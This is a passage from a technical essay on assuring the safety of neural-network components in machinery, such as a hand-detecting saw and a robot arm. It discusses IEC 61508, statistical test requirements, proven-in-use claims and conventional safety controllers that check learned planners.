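| Glove of a kind in the training images, clean lens | 0.09 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dusty lens | 0.0099 | 10⁻³ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Glove unlike any in the training images, clean lens | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 50 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 62 misses in a million approaches. The unfamiliar glove appears in only one approach in ten thousand but causes four fifths of the misses. A designer who had not thought of it would leave out the last row, calculate about 12 misses in a million, and have no way to spot the error from the other three rows.

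Severity is the best known of the three terms, because surgeons and insurers have long experience of hand injuries from saws. Developers can estimate the probability of a miss for any situation on their list if they have enough images of it. The probability of the situation itself is harder to estimate because it depends on the workshop. If the lens is dusty in a tenth of approaches instead of a hundredth, the total risk more than doubles, even though the network is the same. Residual risk therefore depends on both the network and its operating conditions, so a manufacturer cannot give a figure for the network alone.

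Unlisted situations are a bigger problem, because leaving one out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. A designer probably should add a row for "everything else", but would have to guess both of its probabilities.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

Two kinds of uncertainty enter this sum. The first is variability, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Even if all the probabilities are known exactly, nobody can predict whether the next hand will wear a glove. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which more observation can reduce. For example, the designer may not know how often operators wear gloves, or how the network responds to a padded one.

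Engineers are used to stating how uncertain a measurement is. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes treating perception as a form of measurement and using its uncertainty as a performance measure when defining safety requirements. A network seems to make this easy, because it already produces a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.97 for "hand" might be taken to mean a 3 per cent chance of error.

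Burton and colleagues illustrate why that is risky. A network might put the probability of a pedestrian in part of a video image at 83 per cent. In the next image, which looks the same to a person, it might give the same object a 26 per cent probability of being human and 67 per cent of being a road sign. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but at least one score must be a poor guide to what is there. With a threshold of 0.3, the saw would stop at the first image and keep running at the second.

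Even steady scores would not measure lack of knowledge. Training fits the scores to the labels, so at best they are right on average, meaning that about 80 per cent of the images with a score of 0.8 show a hand. But this holds only for images like those the developers checked. The saw's network has one output, which runs from "no hand" to "hand", and none for "unlike anything in training". Given an image of a padded glove, it still outputs a number between 0 and 1, which may well be 0.02, close to "no hand".

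Developers can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This often helps, but networks trained on the same images may all fail to detect the same glove, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the table is clear.

### Are a frozen network's errors systematic or random?

The saw's network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic on the usual definition. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on artificial intelligence in machine protection, Beckers (2025) agrees that such systems are deterministic at their core, but explains that people often perceive them as non-deterministic because tiny changes in the conditions can greatly affect the decision.

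Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, draw the opposite conclusion for assessment. One works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, the other for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, comparable to fitting a straight line to points on a graph. The developers estimate the parameters from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different ones, so decisions based on them have a probability of error. Braband and Schäbe would count this towards random dangerous failures and give the algorithm part of the failure allowance that normally belongs to the hardware. Unlike ordinary software, the algorithm would then have to be predictable only in a statistical sense.

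The developer has to choose a model that suits the problem, train it on data that represent later use, detect outliers and justify the measure of how well the model fits. A model can be wrong even when its summary statistics look good, as shown by four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Their usual summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places, yet a straight line suits only one of them. Another follows a curve, and a single point distorts the line in the third and determines it entirely in the fourth.

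Both sides are describing something real. The network's errors are fixed, like a pothole that every car hits when it drives over that spot. But the images that expose those errors arrive irregularly, so the errors have a measurable rate, just as a council can count how many cars hit the pothole per day because traffic arrives more or less by chance. That rate depends on the traffic as much as on the pothole. It would change overnight if the council diverted a bus route down the street, and so would the saw's rate if a supplier sent new gloves to a hundred joineries.

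The evidence an assessor asks for depends on how the errors are classified. If they are systematic, the manufacturer needs a record of good development work but does not need a failure rate for the network. The existing measures fit a network badly, as Salay and Czarnecki's count suggests, so the assessor has little to check that record against. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that a second, identical channel generally does not control systematic faults, so the manufacturer gets no credit for adding one.

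If the errors count as random, the manufacturer needs a number for the network's share of the PL e allowance and would have to demonstrate it by testing. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the test images resemble those from the workshop. Braband and Schäbe therefore require all copies of the system to work in similar environments.

Defenders of the random view would have to guard against assuming that two channels fail independently. Designers are used to multiplying the probabilities of random failures across two channels, but two copies of one network that receive the same image will miss the same hand every time. Two cameras at different angles produce different images, but both channels may still miss a hand in an unusual glove, because the glove looks unusual from either angle.

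An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose that 5,000 saws, all used about equally, together miss one hand in a million approaches, and that nearly all the misses happen on one saw in a joinery where workers wear padded gloves. The manufacturer may find the average tolerable, but that saw misses roughly one hand in 200 and will keep doing so until someone changes the gloves or the network.

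It seems most defensible to accept a failure rate only for a fixed version of the network under stated operating conditions, and to require the development measures as well. The rate has little meaning without those conditions. It is still needed because the development record doesn't show how often the saw fails to detect a hand, which is what the buyer most wants to know.

### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

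One table in IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence but does not ban it, although people sometimes cite the standard as having settled the matter. Braband and Schäbe report that Table A.2 of part 3, which lists techniques for designing the architecture of safety-related software, marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The saw, at PL d or PL e, would fall within this range. The table gives the same mark to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after giving reasons and agreeing them with the assessor.

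The entry is also narrower than it looks. The explanation in part 7 of the standard describes systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance. According to the explanation, developers might derive the rules for these systems directly from the specifications and check the rules against them. This fits the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades much better than a network trained on images. Braband and Schäbe read the entry as advice against using artificial intelligence to respond to faults in the control system, because this would make the system unpredictable. The saw's network performs the safety function itself and repairs nothing, a use the entry does not cover.

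Klüver and colleagues report a broader interpretation, in which the 2010 edition does not recommend artificial intelligence in safety-related systems, even for diagnostics. The wording supports the narrower reading, but that reading helps a manufacturer little. Even if the one row in Table A.2 does not apply to a network, the rest of part 3 still does, including the requirements for a specification and for verification against it.

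A third edition is in preparation, and voting on part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The listed changes include clarifying the scope for artificial intelligence by "software technology class" and adding references to external guidance. Under the draft scope that BSI published for comment, part 1 would apply as it stands to class I software algorithms. For class II, it would apply only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on functional safety and artificial intelligence. A network to which the existing methods apply only in part would presumably belong to class II.

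This change of scope matters more than what happens to the row in Table A.2, because the row never covered networks that perform a safety function. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of part 3, keeps the annex on selecting techniques and measures binding. Part 3 became a final draft in June 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. According to ISO/IEC, its third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026. Until these documents appear, the 2010 edition remains in force, and the saw's manufacturer has no agreed list of measures for training a network that stops a blade.

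## Can testing show that a learned component fails rarely enough?

Without an agreed list of measures for training a network, a manufacturer could instead test the trained network on many hands and count how many it misses. An assessor would then need a limit to compare that count with, and would have to decide how much of the limit to allot to the network.

### A share of the permitted failures

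Braband and Schäbe show how the algorithm could take up part of the failure allowance, using the example of a SIL 1 function, which may fail in at most one demand in ten. They allocate 0.05 of this 0.1 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into two classes by a single measured number. In each class, the numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a certain mean and a certain spread (standard deviation). The paper leaves the values open, so the following ones are illustrative. Suppose the saw's network condensed every image into one number. Images with a hand centre on 0, images with only wood centre on 4, and both have a spread of 1. The saw stops whenever the number is 2 or less. It misses a hand whose number is above 2, which is two spreads above the mean for hands:

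P(miss) = 1 − Φ((2 − 0) / 1) ≈ 0.023

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The result is just within the 0.025 that Braband and Schäbe allot to such errors at SIL 1.

At SIL 4, the limit for the whole function is 0.0001, and the same split leaves 0.000025 for these errors. The threshold must then lie 4.06 spreads from the mean for hands. If it is halfway between the classes, their means must be about 8.1 spreads apart. A limit a thousand times stricter therefore requires only about twice the separation.

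It is easy only because a bell curve falls off steeply. Suppose one hand in a hundred wears an unusual glove, and the numbers for these hands also centre on 0 but have a spread of 3. About 9 per cent of them lie beyond the threshold, which raises the overall miss probability to about 0.0009, about 35 times the allotment. A sample of 100 hands would include only one from this group on average, so the developers could easily overlook it. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the engineer knows the true distribution.

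In practice, developers also have to estimate the means and spreads from samples. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with the least favourable value that the data reasonably allow. For hands, that means a higher mean and a larger spread. Each of these two bounds has a small probability γ of still being too optimistic, so the budget becomes:

α + 2γ = 0.05

They choose α = 0.025 for the miss probability and γ = 0.0125 for each bound. Adding γ in full means assuming that the network misses every hand if a bound is wrong, which is conservative.

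This allowance can greatly increase the calculated miss probability. If 100 images of hands gave a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the least favourable mean and spread would be about 0.23 and 1.19. That probability would then rise from 0.023 to 0.068, nearly three times the allotted 0.025. To bring it back within the allotment, the developers could look for a measurement that separates the classes by 5.1 spreads instead of 4, or collect about 18,000 images of hands. This example is easy because each image gives one number and the shape of the curve is known. A real image consists of hundreds of thousands of brightness values, and nobody knows the shape of their joint distribution, so the developers have to rely on trials.

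### The rule of three

Suppose the network misses each hand with probability p, and each approach is independent of the others. The probability of n approaches without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean run is unlikely. The largest p that still gives a clean run a 5 per cent chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this is nearly the same as np = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. After n approaches without a miss, the developers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 3/n. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) uses this rule for a frozen network that makes yes-or-no decisions.

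At PL d, the saw may have one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a hand comes too close ten times an hour, this allows one miss in ten million approaches, and the developers need about 30 million test approaches without a miss to show that the saw meets the limit. For a function that acts less than once a year and may fail in one demand in a hundred, 300 trials without a failure are enough. The saw needs far more trials because ISO 13849-1 sets its limits per hour.

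The following table applies the rule to every performance level. It gives the network the whole allowance and assumes ten approaches an hour and 100 test saws, each running 2,000 hours a year.

| PL | Hours without a miss | Approaches without a miss | Time with 100 test saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30,000 | 300,000 | 8 weeks |
| b | 300,000 | 3 million | 1.5 years |
| c | 1 million | 10 million | 5 years |
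| d | 3 million | 30 million | 15 years |
| e | 30 million | 300 million | 150 years |

If the network gets only half the allowance, as in Braband and Schäbe's budget, all the figures double. They conclude that tests or operating experience can demonstrate the required failure rate only at low levels such as SIL 1, which corresponds to PL b and c. For higher levels, they would require an analytical model of the data, like those engineers already use for data transmission.

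A manufacturer could get through the approaches faster with test rigs. A rig that pushes a dummy hand towards the blade every five seconds, day and night, makes about 17,000 approaches a day, so ten rigs would reach 30 million in less than six months. But they would test the same dummy hand every time. Braband and Schäbe warn that artificially enlarging a sample by repeatedly drawing from the same original data makes it only nominally larger. They consider simulation useful if it adds new cases, for example by recombining parts of recorded sensor data.

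The rule of three also requires a test with no misses, which even a good network may not achieve. Suppose the true miss rate is one in 20 million, half the limit. The developers should then expect 1.5 misses in 30 million approaches, and the chance of seeing none is only 22 per cent. The network would therefore fail nearly four out of five such tests, even though it meets the limit.

A larger test can tolerate some misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of random test cases:

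n ≥ (z / d)² p̂

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate, d is the permitted error of the estimate, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the developers expect a miss rate of half the limit and want to be sure the true rate does not exceed the limit, d is also half the limit. For the saw at PL d, this gives about 77 million approaches, in which three or four misses would be normal.

### Is a miss a dangerous failure?

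The calculation so far has treated one miss as one dangerous failure. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, make the same conversion. They borrow it from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour, the probability P of a correct response must satisfy

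P > 1 − L/D

For SIL 3, they quote a required value of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which the formula gives for four demands an hour.

A welded relay, though, leaves every later approach unprotected until someone repairs it, whereas a network that misses one hand may detect the next. Whether this difference matters depends on how often the safety function has to act. On the saw, the next approach comes about six minutes after the relay fails. Either failure therefore exposes roughly one hand to the turning blade before an accident makes people stop the machine, so it is reasonable to count them alike.

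A relay failure and a missed hand can occur at the same rate but pose different risks. A control system can run diagnostics on its relay and stop the saw before the next hand arrives, but nothing in the network's output shows that it has just missed a hand. Some misses do no harm, though, because the operator pulls the hand back in time.

Developers also have to decide what counts as one miss, because the camera takes many images during an approach and overlooking the hand in one of them may not matter. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a missed detection over n images for a system that recognises signs. If the system needs x detections in n images to confirm a sign, n − x + 1 misses cause it to fail. Suppose the saw stops when two of three successive images show a hand, and the network overlooks the hand in 1 per cent of images. If the errors were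 independent, the saw would miss about 3 approaches in 10,000. If the errors are caused by an unfamiliar glove that looks much the same in all three images, the figure is closer to 1 in 100.

### Failure-free hours in use

A manufacturer can also gather evidence after the sale. Under the standards, a component is "proven in use" if enough operating experience supports its reliability. Braband and Schäbe cite 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, and remark that so many hours are hard to accumulate.

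The paper's figures of 300 million hours for SIL 4 and 3 million for SIL 1 are inconsistent. SIL 4 permits fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, for which the rule of three gives 300 million hours. SIL 1 permits fewer than 10⁻⁵, for which it gives 300,000 hours. The paper's 3 million would be right for demonstrating 10⁻⁶, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, but the strict end of the SIL 4 band would require 3 billion hours. A manufacturer should therefore not plan a SIL 1 claim around the paper's figure. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, part 7 of IEC 61508 contains the quantitative criteria for such claims.

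A fleet of 5,000 saws, each running 2,000 hours a year, would accumulate 10 million hours annually. That would be enough for PL d in under four months and for PL e in three years. But people would be relying on the network for protection before anyone had shown that it fails rarely enough. Braband and Schäbe's 2022 article suggests avoiding this by running the network alongside without letting it make any decisions. On the saw, another protective device would guard the operator while the manufacturer recorded what the network would have done.

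Morikawa and Matsubara list strict conditions for a proven-in-use claim. The software and the processor must stay exactly the same, the record must cover a long period, such as a year or more, and nobody may retrain the network. A manufacturer who improves the network after eleven months has to start the record again. The saws' records will show which hands the network misses, but the manufacturer has an incentive not to use them for retraining, because that would invalidate the statistical claim.

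Two papers from 1993 had already argued that running conventional software without failure reveals little about its reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour in a practical amount of time. PL e begins at this rate. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is only about one half.

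Their result follows from a short calculation. If every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without failure the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and integrating over all λ gives a ½ chance of surviving another t hours. After three million hours without failure, assessors can therefore give the program even odds of surviving the next three million, but they can't be confident that it will survive a hundred million. To claim more, they need other grounds for trusting the program, such as knowledge of how it was built.

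### After the first miss

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine such prior grounds with the operating record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a cautious version in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior opinion, and calculates the lowest confidence compatible with it. In their example, the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that a monitor in a driverless car makes no more than about one error in ten billion decisions, and wants to reach 95 per cent confidence in a somewhat weaker limit.

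The level of detail in the monitor's records makes no difference until the monitor makes an error. Then the number of further correct decisions needed to regain confidence depends heavily on whether the records distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Suppose the monitor errs once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of error would need roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while one who takes the type into account would need about ten trillion.

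With weaker prior evidence, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two types of error. If an error of that type then occurs, the worst-case interpretation is that the monitor was not a good one. The assessor can avoid this result with evidence, for example from similar monitors, that neither type of error can be rarer than some practical minimum.

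These are worst-case results, and their illustrative targets are far stricter than a joinery needs, but they still matter for the saw. If its log records only "error", it doesn't distinguish missed hands from needless stops, and an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously may still be too optimistic.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

All these methods treat the network as a closed box and measure only whether its answers are correct. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also examine how the network handles images close to each test image, because a correct answer for one image is weak evidence that it will answer correctly for almost identical ones. Their method combines the error rate in each small region of possible inputs with the probability that an input from that region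 will occur in use.

It has four steps. The developers first divide the possible inputs into cells, small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. To find a suitable size, they measure the shortest distance between two data points with different labels. They then estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by smoothing the recorded data into a continuous distribution. Next, they draw random inputs from each cell and count the network's errors. Finally, they add up the results:

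λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the error rate in cell i and Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into that cell. The sum resembles the one for the saw's residual risk, but it covers thousands of tiny cells instead of four situations a designer thought of. If a joinery's work changes, the developers can in principle keep the error rates and re-estimate only the probabilities Opᵢ.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data made up of labelled points in a square. The shortest distance between points with different labels was 0.004013, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The network misclassified 1.8 per cent of ordinary test data. Its average error rate over all cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised this to 0.49 per cent, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were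 also most common.

The large gap between 1.8 and 0.49 per cent calls for caution. It was even larger in a second artificial data set, where the test error was 8 per cent and the estimate 0.83 per cent. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell error rates to a robust network. But they also assume that the data represent real use, in which case the ordinary test error already estimates the same quantity. One possible cause of the gap is that the method takes the network's own majority decision as correct in cells that contain no data. If the network misclassifies every input in such a cell, which for the saw could be the cell with the padded glove, the method records no error there.

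The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels in an image, so Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated the frequencies in this smaller space and tested only a random sample of small regions around the images. On two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, networks with normal training made more errors in these regions than on the original test images.

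They also applied the method to object detection by a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs. Training on deliberately disturbed images improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. On the ground vehicle, the same training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates showed that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. An ordinary robustness test would not have revealed this trade-off, so the method is useful for comparing versions of a network. Its absolute figures are much weaker evidence because they rest on seven stated assumptions, including that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. Even the best published estimates are far from one miss in ten million.

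### A robot just under the limit for PL d

A recent robot experiment reached the range that machinery standards require. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999 per cent confidence, which is below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶.

In their system, one network locates 13 of a person's joints in images from two cameras, and another predicts where the joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. The system draws a sphere around each predicted position and connects the spheres into a rough outline of the body. The robot makes a movement only if it can stop without touching this outline.

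The size of the spheres comes from conformal prediction, a method for attaching error bounds to any predictor. The researchers set aside some recordings, compare the predictions with the true positions, and make the spheres large enough to contain 99.99 per cent of these positions. The guarantee carries over to new cases only if they are statistically interchangeable with the ones set aside. In the test data, 1.6 positions in 10,000 lay outside their spheres instead of the intended 1, so the condition did not hold perfectly even there. Without this calibration, the failure rate would have been 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, far above the limit.

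Thumm and colleagues distinguish a prediction failure F, in which at least one joint leaves its sphere, from a dangerous failure D, in which the robot also touches the person despite having judged its movement safe. With N checks per hour, the rate is

PFH = N · P(F) · P(D | F)

About 1.3 per cent of predictions failed. The robot checks its movement every four milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour, so if every failed prediction were dangerous, there would be about 11,700 dangerous failures an hour. The low figure comes almost entirely from the small value of P(D | F). To estimate it, the researchers replayed the failed predictions in a simulation, with the person at random positions around the robot, and found 4 dangerous contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements.

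Counting only contacts makes sense because misjudging the position of an elbow across the room harms nobody. But the result then depends on where people stand. In the simulation, the person was always within ten metres of the robot and was in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. The result would be different in a workshop where someone works beside the robot all day.

The huge number of placements also involved few human movements. All of them replayed the same 436 failed predictions, and the test recordings showed a single person. The researchers excluded movements faster than two metres per second, the speed the relevant standard assumes. The placements provide good evidence about positions and timing, but hardly any about people with other bodies, clothes or habits.

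The result also takes up 95 per cent of the allowance for PL d, leaving only 5 per cent for the cameras, the computer and the robot's brakes. It would fail under Braband and Schäbe's even split. Thumm and colleagues describe the figure as necessary but not sufficient for PL d, since their system has only one channel and a grade requires more than a low failure rate. They have shown that a vision system can reach the required order of magnitude under defined test conditions, but they have not shown this for a factory.

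### Four assumptions behind the counts

**The test data represent real use.** This assumption probably matters most. In the earlier illustrative table, the unfamiliar glove alone caused 50 misses in a million approaches, 500 times what PL d allows at ten approaches an hour. If nobody wears such a glove in the test, 30 million approaches without a miss provide no evidence about it. Braband and Schäbe consider representative testing feasible, especially where developers can collect data automatically and check the sample against a few relevant parameters. On the saw, these might include light, dust, gloves and the type of wood, but the check works only for parameters that someone has thought of.

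**The trials must be independent.** Images from the same video are correlated. If a camera takes 100 images a second and an approach lasts 0.3 seconds, 30 million images show only a million approaches. The rule of three then supports a limit of 3 in a million approaches, not 1 in 10 million images. Thumm and colleagues reduced their sample size according to how strongly successive failures were correlated, because each of their predictions uses 50 successive poses and shares 49 of them with the next.

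Whole approaches can also depend on each other, for example when one operator works all afternoon with the same gloves under the same lamp. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence grows at first with every error-free decision but eventually falls, approaching zero in the long run. This is because an extremely long clean run may reflect a long spell of easy conditions instead of a good classifier. More of the same evidence would not show which is true, so after a while the manufacturer gains more from moving the test saw to another joinery than from running it for longer.

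Braband and Schäbe list an unchanging operating environment among their minimum requirements. Few joineries could promise that for ten years. Even if the manufacturer restricts the claim to stated operating conditions, someone has to notice when the workshop no longer meets them.

Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are correct, and they name uncertain labels as a problem that their method does not model. They also explain why some labels are hard to obtain. When a monitor brakes a car and no accident follows, that does not show the braking was necessary, so engineers have to work out what would have happened without it. The same applies when the saw stops its blade.

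A careful labelling team that errs once in 100,000 labels would mislabel 300 of 30 million approaches, while PL d allows about three misses. The team can recheck every case where the label and the network disagree, but this won't catch mistakes that both make. If only two fingertips show behind a board, a person may overlook them as easily as the network does, and the test then records a missed hand as a correct decision. Developers could avoid this by tracking the hand with a wrist sensor, as long as the sensor does not make the hand easier for the network to recognise.

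## Can a conventional safety function carry the risk instead?

If testing can't show that a network fails rarely enough, designers can try to build the machine so that nobody's safety depends on the network. The network controls the machine's work, while a simple conventional system enforces limits on speed, force, position or distance.

### One movement of a robot

Suppose a robot arm in the joinery lifts boards from a stack and lays them on the feed table of an automatic saw. The boards differ in size and lie at odd angles, so a network plans each movement from a camera image. A separate safety controller runs a short program of written rules and, together with its sensors and the brakes, meets PL d. Encoders in the joints measure the arm's position and speed, and a laser scanner measures the distance to anyone who approaches.

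The controller lets the arm move only inside a fixed box, at no more than one metre per second, and only while nobody is within 1.5 metres of it. The arm needs half a second to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres and the arm covers at most 50. The designer adds 20 centimetres for measurement errors, which brings the total to 1.5 metres.

The network first proposes a path with a top speed of 1.4 metres per second. The controller rejects it, and the arm does not move. The next path has a top speed of 0.9 metres per second and stays inside the box, and the nearest person is three metres away, so the controller releases the drives. During the movement it keeps comparing the measured position and speed with the limits, because a motor can overshoot even if the planned path was within them. Halfway through, a joiner walks over to fetch an offcut.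 When the joiner is 1.5 metres away, the controller brakes the arm, whatever the network is proposing. The arm moves again only after the joiner has left and someone has pressed a reset button.

### Why the safety claim rests on the checker

If every movement the network proposed were dangerous, the arm would get no work done, but it would not hurt anyone as long as the controller stopped it. The PL d limit on dangerous failures of the protective system does not depend on how good the network is. An assessor can therefore concentrate on the controller, its sensors and the brakes, for which established methods exist.

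Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to use artificial intelligence without an extensive safety assessment. Either its behaviour has no critical consequences, as with a network that counts finished boards, or all its dangerous decisions are checked and blocked by a sufficiently simple conventional system that has the necessary SIL. A risk analysis has to support either claim. An assistance system can often meet the first condition, because Braband and Schäbe see no need for a SIL where a human can always override the system.

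The checker protects only against hazards that someone has expressed as a limit, so covering every hazard is difficult. An arm that stays within its permitted space and speed limit can still drop a board on someone's foot. The designer has to notice this hazard and add, for example, a gripper that stays closed when the power fails.

The monitor must also be independent of the network. Morikawa and Matsubara would treat the learned component as unrelated to safety only if engineers have looked for and removed any shared causes of failure and any failures that could spread from one part to the other. If both programs run on one processor, the network could take up so much computing time that the controller reacts too late. The monitor also has to meet the SIL that the learned component would otherwise need.

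Even an independent network can affect the risk by changing how often the checker has to act. Suppose a chemical reactor's emergency shutdown develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and is tested every year. Its probability of failure on demand is about one in a hundred. If the reactor needs a shutdown once in ten years, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller makes a shutdown necessary every month, nearly every hidden fault will cause an accident before the next test can find it, and accidents happen roughly once in 50 years. The robot's controller avoids this problem because its hourly limit already allows for constant demand.

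A person could act as the checker instead, but this is less dependable. In TR 5469, a technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety, ISO/IEC (2024) gives the example of a driver who doesn't know that there is black ice on the road. The automated car seems to be going too slowly, so the driver takes over and adds a risk.

### Learning within fixed limits

ISO applied the same idea to machinery in a short 2021 technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5. It explains how to include machine learning that is designed to act within specific limits in a risk assessment under ISO 12100. It excludes machines designed to go beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, as well as safety systems that use artificial intelligence, such as safety-related sensors. The report therefore covers the robot with its safety controller but not the saw's hand detection.

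One of ISO's examples is a laser cutter that removes finished parts from a metal sheet with suction cups and 180 pins. If a part jams, the machine tries another way to remove it, and the results help all machines of the same type improve. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so ISO sees no additional hazard even though the machines continue to learn. This does not settle whether the law permits such changes after the sale.

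Another example is a driverless vehicle that chooses its own route and speed in a factory where people may appear anywhere. Here the learning does add risk, for example through higher speeds or sudden turns. The measures are conventional in form: a fixed boundary, sensors that detect people and slow or stop the vehicle, and a speed at which a collision would do no harm. ISO concludes that the ordinary method of risk assessment can fully address the risks from artificial intelligence, provided the manufacturer has specified the limits of use. This conclusion offers limited reassurance because the scope leaves out the hardest cases, including the sensors the vehicle needs if they use learning.

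A conventional limit works well when a single measurement reveals the hazard. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a case, the fuelling of ships with hydrogen. Two learned models estimate the leakage rate and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. On data from experiments in an open-ended channel, the estimated rate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average. Even if the forecast is wrong, a separate conventional system shuts down the fuelling when the hydrogen concentration reaches about 4 per cent in air, the level at which it can burn.

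### When only the network can recognise the hazard

No single measurement distinguishes a hand from wood as a hydrogen sensor distinguishes 3 per cent from 5. The saw's designer might try a light curtain around the blade. Ding and colleagues cite the formula from ISO 13855 for its minimum distance from the hazard:

S = K·T + C

K is the speed of approach, which the standard sets at 2,000 millimetres per second for a hand. T is the total stopping time, and C is a supplement of 8(d − 14) millimetres for a curtain that detects objects of d millimetres. With a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a curtain that detects 14-millimetre objects, S is 200 millimetres. The curtain would protect the hand, but like any general obstacle detector, it would also stop the saw for every board.

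A conventional program that searched the camera image for skin colour would confuse hands with pale beech and miss most gloves. Flehmig and colleagues also doubt that conventional controllers can reliably handle unstructured data such as images. A conventional controller can still stop the blade when the camera fails or the network delivers no result. But when the network outputs "no hand", the controller has nothing to check that result against. The network then performs the safety function itself, and neither of Braband and Schäbe's ways of avoiding an assessment is available.

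Sometimes a conventional safety function can use another physical property. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a circuit could detect a finger that touches the blade and trigger a very fast brake. If this circuit alone achieved the necessary risk reduction, the network could be added to stop the blade earlier. However, wet wood also conducts, and the circuit reacts only after the finger has reached the teeth.

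### When the limits make the machine useless

A designer can make almost any robot safe by slowing it down enough, but then nobody may want to buy it. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project in which the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS examined this trade-off for the manufacturer Hitachi. Researchers trained a simulated robot arm by trial and error to move a cube while a worker entered its workspace. They then added protective measures around the learned planner and ran 10,000 test scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. But the measures also stopped some movements that the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures for it.

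How much a limit slows work depends on the workplace. If joiners come within 1.5 metres of the robot arm 100 times an hour and each stop lasts ten seconds, the arm stands still for 28 per cent of the time. A driverless vehicle loses time by travelling more slowly. Reducing the speed of a 500-kilogram vehicle from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from about 560 joules to about 23, but a 90-metre journey then takes five minutes instead of one. A learned choice of route is unlikely to make up the lost time.

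Relaxing the limits when they seem unnecessary recovers working time, but it makes the learned component part of the safety function again. For example, a second network might predict that a joiner will walk past the arm, and the controller would then let the arm keep moving. If the prediction is wrong, the arm could injure the joiner. The robot that Thumm and colleagues tested relies on predictions of this kind.

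### When stopping is dangerous

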